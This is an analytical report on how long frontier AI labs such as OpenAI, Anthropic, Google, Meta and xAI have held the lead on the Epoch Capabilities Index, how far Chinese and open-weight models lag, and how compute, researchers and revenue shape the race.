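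Having more labs also creates more chances of an accident. If five labs each run an independent 5% risk of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is about 23%. A single lab with a 20% risk, four times that of each of the five, would still be less likely to cause a disaster than the five labs together, but outsiders could not easily stop it from misusing its power.

The argument that close rivals check each other conflicts with the hope for a careful leader. A lead long enough to allow a year of safety research might also let the lab dominate everyone else, while a close race that keeps power divided leaves every lab little time to be careful. If close rivals do check each other, they should expose one another's failures, and customers should be able to refuse a lab's terms by switching to a competitor. Both should become harder as one lab pulls ahead.

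## How long labs have held the lead, and how some lost it

The same lab should hold first place for years if money keeps it in front, but rivals should match each new model within months if leads disappear quickly. The longest consistent record for checking this is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which has scores for most of the important models released since the start of 2023.

### How the ECI works

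No single benchmark covers the whole period, because a test that defeated every model in 2023 soon becomes too easy to tell the best ones apart. Epoch AI therefore combines more than 50 benchmarks. For each one it fits an S-shaped curve that gives the score to expect from a model of any ability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − d)))

Here C is the model's ECI, d is the benchmark's difficulty (the ECI at which a model would score 50%), and a is how steeply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together.

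Suppose a is 0.2 and two models have ECIs of 150 and 160. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140, they should score 88% and 98%. On one with a difficulty of 160, they should score 12% and 50%. The harder benchmark separates them much better, so Epoch AI learns more from it about how far apart they are.

A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI. The units mean nothing by themselves, but Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete.

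Some of the results come from the developers, who may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch AI tries to correct for this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. A model that is excellent at one kind of work can also get a low ECI. Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds new results, which can change the order when two models are close. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the July data, but 0.8 points behind it in the September data.

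### How long a model stays first

In July 2026 Epoch AI measured how long each leading model had stayed at the top. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The next longest leads were 98 days for OpenAI's o1, 96 for o1-mini and 84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The seventeen models that took first place after GPT-4 held it for a median of about seven weeks.

Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, however small the margin. Claude 3 Opus took first place from GPT-4 after a year, with a score only 0.3 points higher, although each score is uncertain by several points. If the two models were tied, OpenAI kept at least a share of first place until Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, 15 months after GPT-4.

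Models that improve more on the previous leader seem to hold the lead longer. The reasoning models o1-mini and o1 each beat the previous leader by more than six points, while no other model since GPT-4 has done so by much more than three. They also held the lead longer than any other model except GPT-4. A new method can therefore keep a lab ahead for about three months, but most new models are small improvements that another small improvement soon overtakes.

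Progress has also sped up. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, an article in The Decoder, interprets short stays at the top as a sign of fiercer competition, but also calls GPT-4 an outlier when it came out. Using GPT-4 as the starting point therefore exaggerates how much leads have shrunk.

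### How long a lab stays first

A model also loses the top spot when its own lab releases a better one. In the September data, eight of the 17 changes after GPT-4 were OpenAI replacing one of its own models. The seven-week median treats each model separately, so adding up the days each lab led gives a very different result.

| Lab | Days in first place, 14 March 2023 to 1 September 2026 | Share | Longest unbroken stay |
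|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,014 | 80% | 352 days |
| Anthropic | 208 | 16% | 84 days |
| Google | 45 | 4% | 23 days |
| Meta, xAI and all Chinese labs | 0 | 0% | none |

These totals depend on some close results. By the July scores, Fable 5 never led, which would raise OpenAI's share to 87% and cut Anthropic's to 10%.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Artificial Analysis, and it took first place on the ECI. By November the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were level at about 174. OpenAI led for between 74% and 81% of the whole period up to early December, depending on who led on each day of the autumn.

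However, a lab can spend most of its time in first place without ever being far ahead. A better measure of a lead is how long another lab takes to match the leading model. The table shows this time for some of the leaders, using the September scores.

| Model | Days as the top model | Days until another lab matched it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 352 | 352 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 | 84 |
| o1 | 98 | 98 |
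| o3 | 55 | 216 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 49 | 96 |

The 17 models that led after GPT-4 had a median lead of 86 days, or about 12 weeks. o3's lead was the longest, but that figure is misleading because xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 after 84 days. OpenAI has usually been about three months ahead of its nearest rival, and it has kept that lead by releasing another model before the rival caught up. This fits both the view that rivals catch up quickly and the view that a rich lab can keep renewing its lead.

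Models improved unusually quickly in the autumn. Epoch AI's trend implied a top score of about 168 in mid-November, and the actual score of 174 is near the upper end of the margin of error. The best score rose by more than 11 points in the five months after Fable 5 came out in June, roughly twice the usual rate. If that pace continues, a rival that stays three months behind will have a larger gap in ability to close than before.

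### Open-weight and Chinese models

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best closed ones on average, a gap of about 7 points. Its latest estimate, from May 2026, is four months and 8 points, which it compares with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer on narrower tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in understanding photographs of furniture assembly, and a similar lag in cybersecurity.

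The best open-weight models now come from China, so the two lags are nearly the same. For each Chinese model, the table below shows the first model worldwide to score at least as high and how much earlier it came out.

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | First model to score as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1 month |
| Qwen3 (July version) | July 2025 | 144.8 | o3 | 3 months |
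| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 7 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 6 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 months |

DeepSeek-R1 caught up exceptionally quickly. Since late 2025, the lag at release has been four to seven months, and it was shrinking up to July.

The lag is shortest on the day a follower releases a model, and then grows until its next release. The day before Kimi K3 came out, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, whose score a closed American model had passed seven months earlier. Kimi K3's release cut the lag to just over four months. Someone can therefore make China look closer or further behind by choosing a figure from just after or just before a release.

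Some measures suggest there is hardly any gap. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which concluded that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had effectively closed. Chinese models had reached the top five on Arena, but none had taken and held first place. Arena's voters may not notice a difference between two answers to an everyday question, even when the difference between the models is clear on hard problems. The gap on the ECI is still several months.

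The gap may have widened again since the summer. Kimi K3 was 5 points behind the leading model when it came out in July. The leading score has since risen by more than 11 points, so a Chinese developer would have needed to gain as much to stay only 5 points behind. Moonshot's later Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis' index in October, though that index has a different scale.

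### Why unreleased models hide part of the gap

All of these comparisons use release dates, but a lab may have a model for months before releasing it. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a follower finishes an equally good one in August and releases it in September. The measured lag is four months, although the follower finished seven months later. In general, the true lag is the measured lag plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower held back its own.

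Anthropic limited its first Mythos models to selected partners between February and June 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes partners using one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix software flaws before the public could use it. OpenAI ranked first on the ECI throughout those months. If a Mythos model was already better than OpenAI's best public model, some of the days in OpenAI's total should count for Anthropic instead, unless OpenAI also had a better model in private.

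OpenAI had a similar delay with o3. It announced the model in December 2024, three days after releasing o1, but didn't release it until April 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro held first place for three weeks in between. The released o3 scored more than two points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the December version was nearly as good, OpenAI already had a better model than Google's when Google first took the lead.

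A leader looks closer to its followers than it is only if it holds its models back for longer than they do. A lab that builds its reputation by publishing open weights has good reason to release quickly, while a leading lab may need months for safety tests or may prefer to use its best model in its own research. The true gap between the leaders and the open-weight developers is therefore probably longer than four months. The gaps among the three leading labs could be longer or shorter than they look, since all three have unreleased models. In November, OpenAI's internal model was about ten weeks ahead of its released one in pretraining loss, nearly as long as a typical lead.

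### Google: two years behind

Google had the best starting position. It had published the transformer architecture in 2017, owned DeepMind, and had its own chips and an enormous advertising income. But OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, first, in November 2022. Google followed with Bard in March 2023 and merged its two main AI research groups in April.

The merged group started well behind OpenAI. Google's best model that May, PaLM 2, scored 115 on the ECI, 11 points below GPT-4. No Google model on the index passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4 came out. Google took first place in March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, two years after GPT-4, and again that November with Gemini 3 Pro. Both times, OpenAI retook first place within about three weeks.

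Google was able to recover because it had the money. Its parent company, Alphabet, raised its capital spending from $32 billion in 2023 to more than $52 billion in 2024, though much of this went to its other businesses. Google could pay for the attempt from its profits, whereas a start-up two years behind would probably have had trouble raising money at all.

Google's second lead also helped it commercially. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* describes Google that winter as the lab to beat, taking customers from ChatGPT and winning over investors. But by August 2026 its best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was five points behind Fable 5. Gemini 4 then briefly put Google in first place on Artificial Analysis' index.

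Google's history suggests that the lab with the best research ideas won't always have the best models, and that a lab that falls behind can recover.

### OpenAI: often overtaken, never for long

OpenAI had less money than Google but much more than other start-ups. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and reportedly agreed in early 2023 to invest another $10 billion. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March.

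Up to September 2026, OpenAI lost first place on the ECI five times and regained it within three months each time. It took 40 days to overtake Claude 3 Opus, 84 days for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about three weeks for each of the two Gemini models, and 86 days for Fable 5. Three weeks is too short to develop a model from scratch, so OpenAI must already have had its next model well under way when each Gemini model took the lead.

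Spending more on a single model did not always help. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, with about 18 times as much compute as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 still scored five points below o1, which had come out ten weeks earlier. OpenAI stayed in front that winter because of a new training method, reinforcement learning for reasoning, rather than its largest training run.

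Leading the ECI did not protect OpenAI's business. OpenAI had the highest score on all but 23 days from mid-April 2025 to early June 2026. Yet Axios describes Google and then Anthropic as setting the pace in that period, and reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in sales to businesses after its coding tool became popular. OpenAI also missed its own revenue and user targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Axios. OpenAI's position in December 2026 is much weaker than in 2023. It shares first place on the ECI, is second on Artificial Analysis' index, and earns less than Anthropic.

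Executives told Axios that their IT departments avoid long commitments to a single model so that they can switch suppliers. This makes a short lead less valuable, because buyers expect to switch again. It also helps a lab that has fallen behind win customers back.

### Meta: close, far behind, and close again

Meta nearly caught up in 2024 by building a very large open-weight model. Llama 3.1 405B came out that July and scored 129, one point below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leader at the time. The first model to reach that score had come out only about five weeks earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1 405B took nearly twice as much compute to train as GPT-4.

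Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025. The better one, Maverick, scored 133, nearly 12 points below the leader. DeepSeek-V3 had matched that score more than three months earlier, and DeepSeek's R1 was well ahead of Maverick. Maverick was not a reasoning model, and Epoch AI estimates that Meta trained it with only about a seventeenth of the compute it had used for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta also announced a far larger model called Behemoth but did not release it with the others. The disappointing result shows that a large budget doesn't guarantee that a lab will choose the right thing to train, but it doesn't show what Meta's whole budget could achieve.

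Meta responded by spending heavily. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new lab. It reportedly offered some researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million to leave its rivals.

The new lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, ten months after the Scale deal. Until then Meta's best score on the ECI was Maverick's, which other labs had passed almost 19 months earlier. Muse Spark cut that lag to less than five months, but the lag then stopped shrinking. Muse Spark 1.2, released in August, came six months after the first model to reach its score and was seven points below the leader.

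Meta looks better on other tests. In September, Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark 1.3 a score of 48, compared with 53 for the two leaders and 47 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. On either index, the hiring spree brought Meta back to the group just behind the leaders in under a year.

### xAI: a fast arrival

Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023, four months after GPT-4 came out. The company built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips and said it had got them running in 122 days. In July 2025, two years after the announcement, Grok 4 scored 146.9 on the ECI, 0.6 points below OpenAI's o3-pro. That difference is well within the margin of error, so xAI had more or less reached the frontier.

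xAI used a lot of compute to train its Grok models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, announced in February 2025, took about ten times as much compute to train as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a week later and which scored nearly three points higher. Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4 took several times as much compute as GPT-5, which beat it by three points the next month. Epoch AI labels the Grok 4 and GPT-5 compute estimates speculative.

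xAI then fell back. Grok 4.20 was four points behind the leader in February 2026, and Grok 4.6 was six points behind in August. The company had not stopped improving, since Grok 4.6 scored nine points higher than Grok 4, but the leaders had improved faster. In 13 months xAI's gap grew from almost nothing to about half a year.

xAI's record supports a limited version of the argument that money buys a place at the frontier. With enough money for chips and a founder who could attract investors and engineers, the new company caught up in about two years. To stay level, it needed something it had less of than its rivals, but it isn't clear from the scores whether that was research ideas, experienced staff or good data.

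### Anthropic: ahead in business before it was ahead on the index

Anthropic had much less money than OpenAI or Google when it began to compete with them. In April 2023 it was trying to raise $300 million. Amazon later invested $8 billion in two stages between 2023 and 2024, and Google also invested. Claude 2, released in July 2023, scored almost seven points lower than GPT-4, and Epoch AI tentatively estimates that Anthropic trained it with about a fifth of GPT-4's compute.

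Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index in February 2024, about three years after the company was founded, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took it again that June. Anthropic lost the lead in September 2024 and didn't regain it until Fable 5 came out 21 months later, in June 2026.

Anthropic's sales grew fastest in those months. Axios reports that the company aimed to reach annualised revenue of $30 billion by the end of 2026 and got there eight months early. Its models were never far behind the leader in general ability. Claude Opus 4.6 was about one point behind OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex when both came out on the same day in February 2026. Anthropic's models were also especially good at programming, which businesses were willing to pay for, but being the best at one profitable kind of work does little to raise a model's average across many benchmarks.

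Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue after starting with far less money, which is the strongest evidence that the richest lab doesn't have to win. But two of the world's largest technology companies backed Anthropic, and it now raises and spends sums that only a few companies can match. Its success may show that a lab needs enough money to compete but doesn't need more than all its rivals.

### What five cases can and cannot show

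In all five cases, getting near the front was easier than staying there. Llama 3.1 and Grok 4 were each within about a point of the leader, but their developers later fell at least six points behind. Google has taken first place on the ECI twice and held it for a total of 45 days. Only OpenAI has kept returning to first place for more than three years, and even it was usually only a few months ahead.

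The cases also suggest that a rich company can recover from a serious mistake. Google was two years late and Meta was at one time nearly 19 months behind, but both had other businesses that could pay for another attempt. Neither had to invent the method that had put its rivals ahead, since both built reasoning models after OpenAI had shown that such models worked.

The lead often changed after a lab introduced a new method or product, such as OpenAI's reasoning models or Anthropic's coding tool. Money is harder to connect with the leading labs' ranking. All five had billions of dollars, so comparing them can't show how a lab without that money would have done. The comparison also can't separate the effects of different kinds of spending. Meta, for example, bought researchers, data and chips at about the same time, so nobody can tell from Muse Spark which of them helped.

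Five labs are also a small sample, and they did not develop independently. They hired each other's researchers and read each other's papers, and an invention at one lab changed what the others did. Their histories cover less than four years, during an investment boom in which a lab that had a setback could usually raise more money. The same setback might put a lab out of business when investors are less generous.

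The choice of cases is also a problem because people remember the labs that came close to the front. Epoch AI's data include well-funded labs that did not come close. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, released Falcon-180B in September 2023. It scored more than 14 points below GPT-4, and the institute's next model on the index, which was much smaller, scored even lower. Amazon is one of the world's richest companies, but its Nova Pro scored lower in December 2024 than GPT-4 had 21 months earlier.

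Suppose 20 well-funded organisations try to build a frontier model and each has a one-in-four chance of success, whatever its strategy. About five will succeed, and each will have a convincing story about how its decisions led to success. Some of the 15 failures may have made the same decisions. Someone who studies only the five successes would conclude that a well-funded lab can nearly always catch up, even though 15 of the 20 failed.

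## What money buys: compute, researchers and know-how

Comparing hundreds of models can separate the effects of chips and research skill better than the histories of five labs can. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The three MIT researchers wanted to know whether leading developers have private methods that get more out of the same compute, or mostly just use more of it.

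### How the study separates compute from skill

Mertens and colleagues fitted one equation to all the models:

log-odds of the score = constant + b × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The score comes from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and is adjusted for lucky guesses. Its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, so a score of 50% has log-odds of 0 and one of 90% has log-odds of about 2.2. Compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

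The period term is the same for every model released in the same nine to twelve months, so it measures progress shared by the whole field. The developer term is the same for all of a company's models, so it captures the company's "secret sauce", meaning lasting advantages such as better data or engineering. The remainder is specific to each model and may reflect a speciality, an unusually good or bad training run, or a method the company discovered partway through the period.

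The estimate of b is 0.79, which means that ten times as much compute multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 2.2. A model scoring 20% would rise to 36%, one scoring 50% to 69%, and one scoring 90% to 95%. Dividing any other term by 0.79 converts it into a number of tenfold increases in compute. For example, the term for the last period is 0.69, which is equivalent to 0.88 tenfold increases, or 7.5 times as much compute.

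| Source of the difference | Size, as a multiple of compute |
|---|---|
| Compute of the best model, first period to last | about 5,000 |
| Progress shared by the whole field | 7.5 |
| Major developers compared with small ones | 2.3 (DeepSeek) to about 60 (Microsoft, Nvidia) |
| Efficient and inefficient models from the same company | 41 |

The last row compares the 90th percentile with the 10th. These gaps are large, but the growth in compute is far larger. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best model of the last period, GPT-4.5, scored 85%. Compute alone would have raised the score by more, but GPT-4.5's lower efficiency than OpenAI's other models offset some of the gain.

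Across all 809 models, compute explains only about a third of the variation in score. Differences between developers explain 14 to 18% in the main estimate, and up to 34% in some samples of major developers. Nearly half of the variation in the full sample is specific to individual models.

Private methods matter more for small models that need little compute. Between early 2023 and early 2025, the compute a major developer needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, and private and shared improvements contributed about equally to the drop.

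### How far to trust the result

The study relies mainly on one benchmark. A check on difficult mathematics problems gave similar results, with compute accounting for about three-quarters of performance at the frontier. The data end in March 2025, and Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because they didn't know how much compute these used while answering. When those models are included, progress at the frontier appears less dependent on compute, although compute is still the largest factor. The omission is serious because reasoning was the method that kept OpenAI ahead that winter.

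The evidence for proprietary know-how is also weakest for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the labs that matter most here. The estimates suggest that they used compute roughly nine to thirteen times as efficiently as small developers, but none of the three results is statistically significant. A rough 95% range for OpenAI runs from a fifth as efficient to more than 500 times as efficient. The estimates also include any benefit from training on a stronger model's outputs, so they can overstate a company's own know-how.

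Most closed labs don't publish their training compute, so the study uses estimates from LifeArchitect.ai. Its estimate for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, which looks far too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Even the top of both ranges, with every chip running at its full rated speed, gives only 1.4 × 10²⁷. At a more realistic 35% of rated speed, the total would be 5 × 10²⁶. The best model's compute would then have grown about 600-fold instead of 5,000-fold. If b stayed the same, this smaller increase would still account for almost nine-tenths of the rise in log-odds, so the main finding probably still holds.

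### Why similar budgets don't settle the order

The 80 to 90% figure describes what separates a frontier model from much weaker ones, not what separates two rivals today. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five labs were using at the end of 2025, in H100 chip equivalents.

| Lab | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
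| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI had nearly one and a half times as much compute as Anthropic. If the same ratio held for the compute used to train their models, the equation implies that OpenAI would score about 53% on a test where Anthropic scored 50%. A lab with a tenth of Anthropic's compute would score 31%. But a 41-fold difference in efficiency, the spread within a single company, would raise a score from 50% to 78%. Among labs with similar budgets, a good or bad training run can easily outweigh the difference in chips, while a lab with a tenth of the compute would need exceptional skill or luck in every generation. This fits the record since 2023, in which only rich labs have led, but not always the richest.

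Anthropic has since been closing the compute gap with OpenAI. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold (*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

### Experiments, final runs and customers

The training run that produces a released model accounts for a small part of a lab's research budget. A run on 60,000 H100s rented for 120 days at $2 an hour each, roughly the scale of GPT-4.5, would cost about $350 million. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent almost $2 billion on serving customers and about $5 billion on research compute. Only about $500 million of the research spending went to final runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

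These figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last months of the year. But smaller companies show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. A follower that learns from the leader should need fewer experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of its spending. Z.ai's share doesn't fit that idea, and MiniMax's fits only if its video models are included, since its share is about 12% without them.

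Epoch AI's breakdown of total spending in 2025 shows that the share spent on serving customers varies widely among developers. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they come from press reports, which don't separate staff from other costs.

| Company | Research compute | Serving customers | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full year | 42% | 28% | 30% (staff and other together) | |
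| MiniMax, first nine months | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai, first half | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |

As a lab becomes popular, serving customers tends to take a larger share of its compute. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, after giving research much more in 2024. Anthropic still favours research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts its compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, with less than a third of that for customers. Kahn reports $9.7 billion of research spending for the same months, which is more than the whole compute bill, so it probably includes salaries and other research costs. Safety research gets a small part of the total. Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in a single week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety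 Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

Customers bring in money for research, but they also use chips that researchers want. If a lab divides its chips evenly between customers and research, and customer demand suddenly rises by 40%, serving everyone takes 70% of the chips and leaves 30% for research until more arrive. OpenAI faced this problem in March 2025, when a craze for cartoon-style pictures brought ChatGPT a million new users in an hour. Altman said the company had to do "a lot of unnatural things", including borrowing compute from its researchers, according to UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*. A year later, Anthropic had five major outages in one month.

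A lab can't always move chips from serving customers to research. Microsoft and Amazon run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may have no power to reassign those chips.

Ordering enough compute in advance is hard, and mistakes are expensive. In December 2025 Amodei criticised unnamed rivals for "YOLO-ing", or spending recklessly. taekim argued in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic was likely to suffer for underestimating the growth in demand. Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from 48% the quarter before. About half of that went to short-term capacity, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026).

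Anthropic gets some of its extra computing capacity from xAI, a rival that reached the frontier by buying chips and now earns money by helping Anthropic stay there. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a deal in which Anthropic rents all of xAI's first Memphis data centre and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year.

### The market for researchers

Researchers at the leading American labs earn far more than those at poorer ones. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for lower prices in China, the American labs pay about twice as much. Offers to famous researchers can be hundreds of times higher, as they were during Meta's hiring spree. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there.

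A rich lab can pay researchers more partly because a good idea is worth more to it. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025. If one researcher's idea made that compute 5% more productive, it would be worth about $200 million a year. At Z.ai, which was spending about $370 million a year, the same idea would be worth $18 million. Anthropic could therefore offer that researcher ten times as much as Z.ai could and still come out ahead. A large compute budget thus helps a lab outbid its rivals for researchers, who are also attracted by having more chips to experiment with.

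Researchers don't choose employers on pay alone. Fortune reported in December that Amodei asks new recruits to tell the rival companies they turned down why they did so. Now that Anthropic is publicly listed, it can also pay employees in shares that are easy to sell, though those who have become rich have less need to stay.

Some researchers leave to start labs. Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in 2023. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, and OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, founded Thinking Machines. Investors gave both of the newer companies billions of dollars within about a year. None of the three has held first place on the ECI. Anthropic's founders also took their knowledge from OpenAI, but they then obtained nearly as much compute as OpenAI had. A new lab evidently needs chips as well as know-how to build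 a leading model.

Universities can still improve the methods that labs use. In 2022, a group based mainly at Stanford published FlashAttention, a much faster way to carry out the transformer's central calculation. A group at the University of Waterloo developed the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Universities can also afford to train small models. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% on MMLU-Pro took about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations to train. If the chips ran at a quarter of their rated speed and each cost $2 an hour, training would cost less than $6,000. This excludes the cost of the larger model that Nvidia shrank to make it. The equivalent model of early 2023 would have cost about $280,000 at the same prices.

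A university can't easily test whether a promising idea still works in a model a thousand times larger, but a lab that reads the paper can, so the lab may learn the idea's value before the inventors do.

### Revenue, losses and listings

The developers that publish accounts, or whose accounts have leaked, are mostly spending more than they earn.

| Developer and period | Revenue | Expenses | Stock listing |
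|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $17.5 billion | Nasdaq, November 2026 |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | about $24 billion | none yet |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $314 million | Hong Kong, January 2026 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $27 million | $312 million | Hong Kong, January 2026 |

The OpenAI estimate is calculated from Pejic's statement that OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, and he warns that the two companies' accounting differs. Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company blames expensive short-term compute for the swing to a loss. Price cuts and discounts also cost it about $600 million in revenue between the two quarters, so competition is already reducing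 what a leading lab can charge. Anthropic's net loss, $23.3 billion, was much larger than its operating loss, but most of it was an accounting charge that rose with the company's value.

Anthropic received about $91.6 billion, before fees, from its stock market listing and another $26 billion from a simultaneous private share sale (Anthropic, 2026). The private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the investment arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Several sell Anthropic chips or cloud computing, so some of their money will come back to them as orders. Google also competes with Anthropic, but the shares it bought carry no votes, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

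SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), so xAI can also draw on a large parent. OpenAI confirmed that month that it had filed confidentially for a listing. Pejic thinks OpenAI is now stuck, because investors would probably value it below the $1.25 trillion it last sought privately, and a low price would raise less cash and make its prospects look worse.

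Google and Meta can fund their labs from their other businesses, but OpenAI has to keep raising money. It planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, while its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $40 billion a year. It therefore needs outside money even before it pays its staff. In a downturn, Google could keep funding its lab when OpenAI could not.

But a parent company has other uses for its chips. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind used slightly less than half of Google's share. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, whose outside customers include DeepMind's rivals, and some runs its other products. Meta also needs chips to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Parents' profits are limited too, since the big cloud companies now spend most of their operating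 profits on investment.

### What a stall in revenue would do

Anthropic's spending commitments have grown to $895.4 billion, mostly for compute. About $448 billion of this falls before the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). That is roughly $105 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue is running at $68 billion a year.

If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing and its other costs stayed at about $22 billion a year, it would spend around $60 billion a year more than it earned. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and it has since sold $117.6 billion of shares. That money would last a little over four years at that rate, or less than three if revenue fell by half.

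This calculation is rough because the payments won't be even, and Anthropic could raise more money or rent out spare chips, as xAI has done. In a stall, researchers might at first get more compute, because the lab would have chips that customers weren't using. Later the lab would need to save money, and experiments would be an obvious thing to cut because they don't earn anything in the year they take place. A lab with less cash would have to start saving sooner. Pejic describes OpenAI, and Anthropic before its listing, as "just a single bear market away from falling behind".

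So far the opposite has happened. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the two companies' combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

### Limits that money alone does not remove

Chip supply limits how much compute a lab can buy, however much money it has. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) forecast that the big cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still fall short of demand. By May, renting a chip cost about 30% more than at the start of the year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into one unit. Adding capacity for either requires new factories, which take time to build, so in the short run a lab that bids more mostly takes chips from another buyer.

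The leading labs have been able to increase their compute faster than the chip industry increases its output because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share was 20% and they quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, they will use about 40% of it after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. From then on, their compute can grow only as fast as the supply. For them to keep quadrupling it, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, starting from about $1 trillion. A rich lab's advantage in compute could therefore stop growing around 2030 even if investors were still willing to pay.

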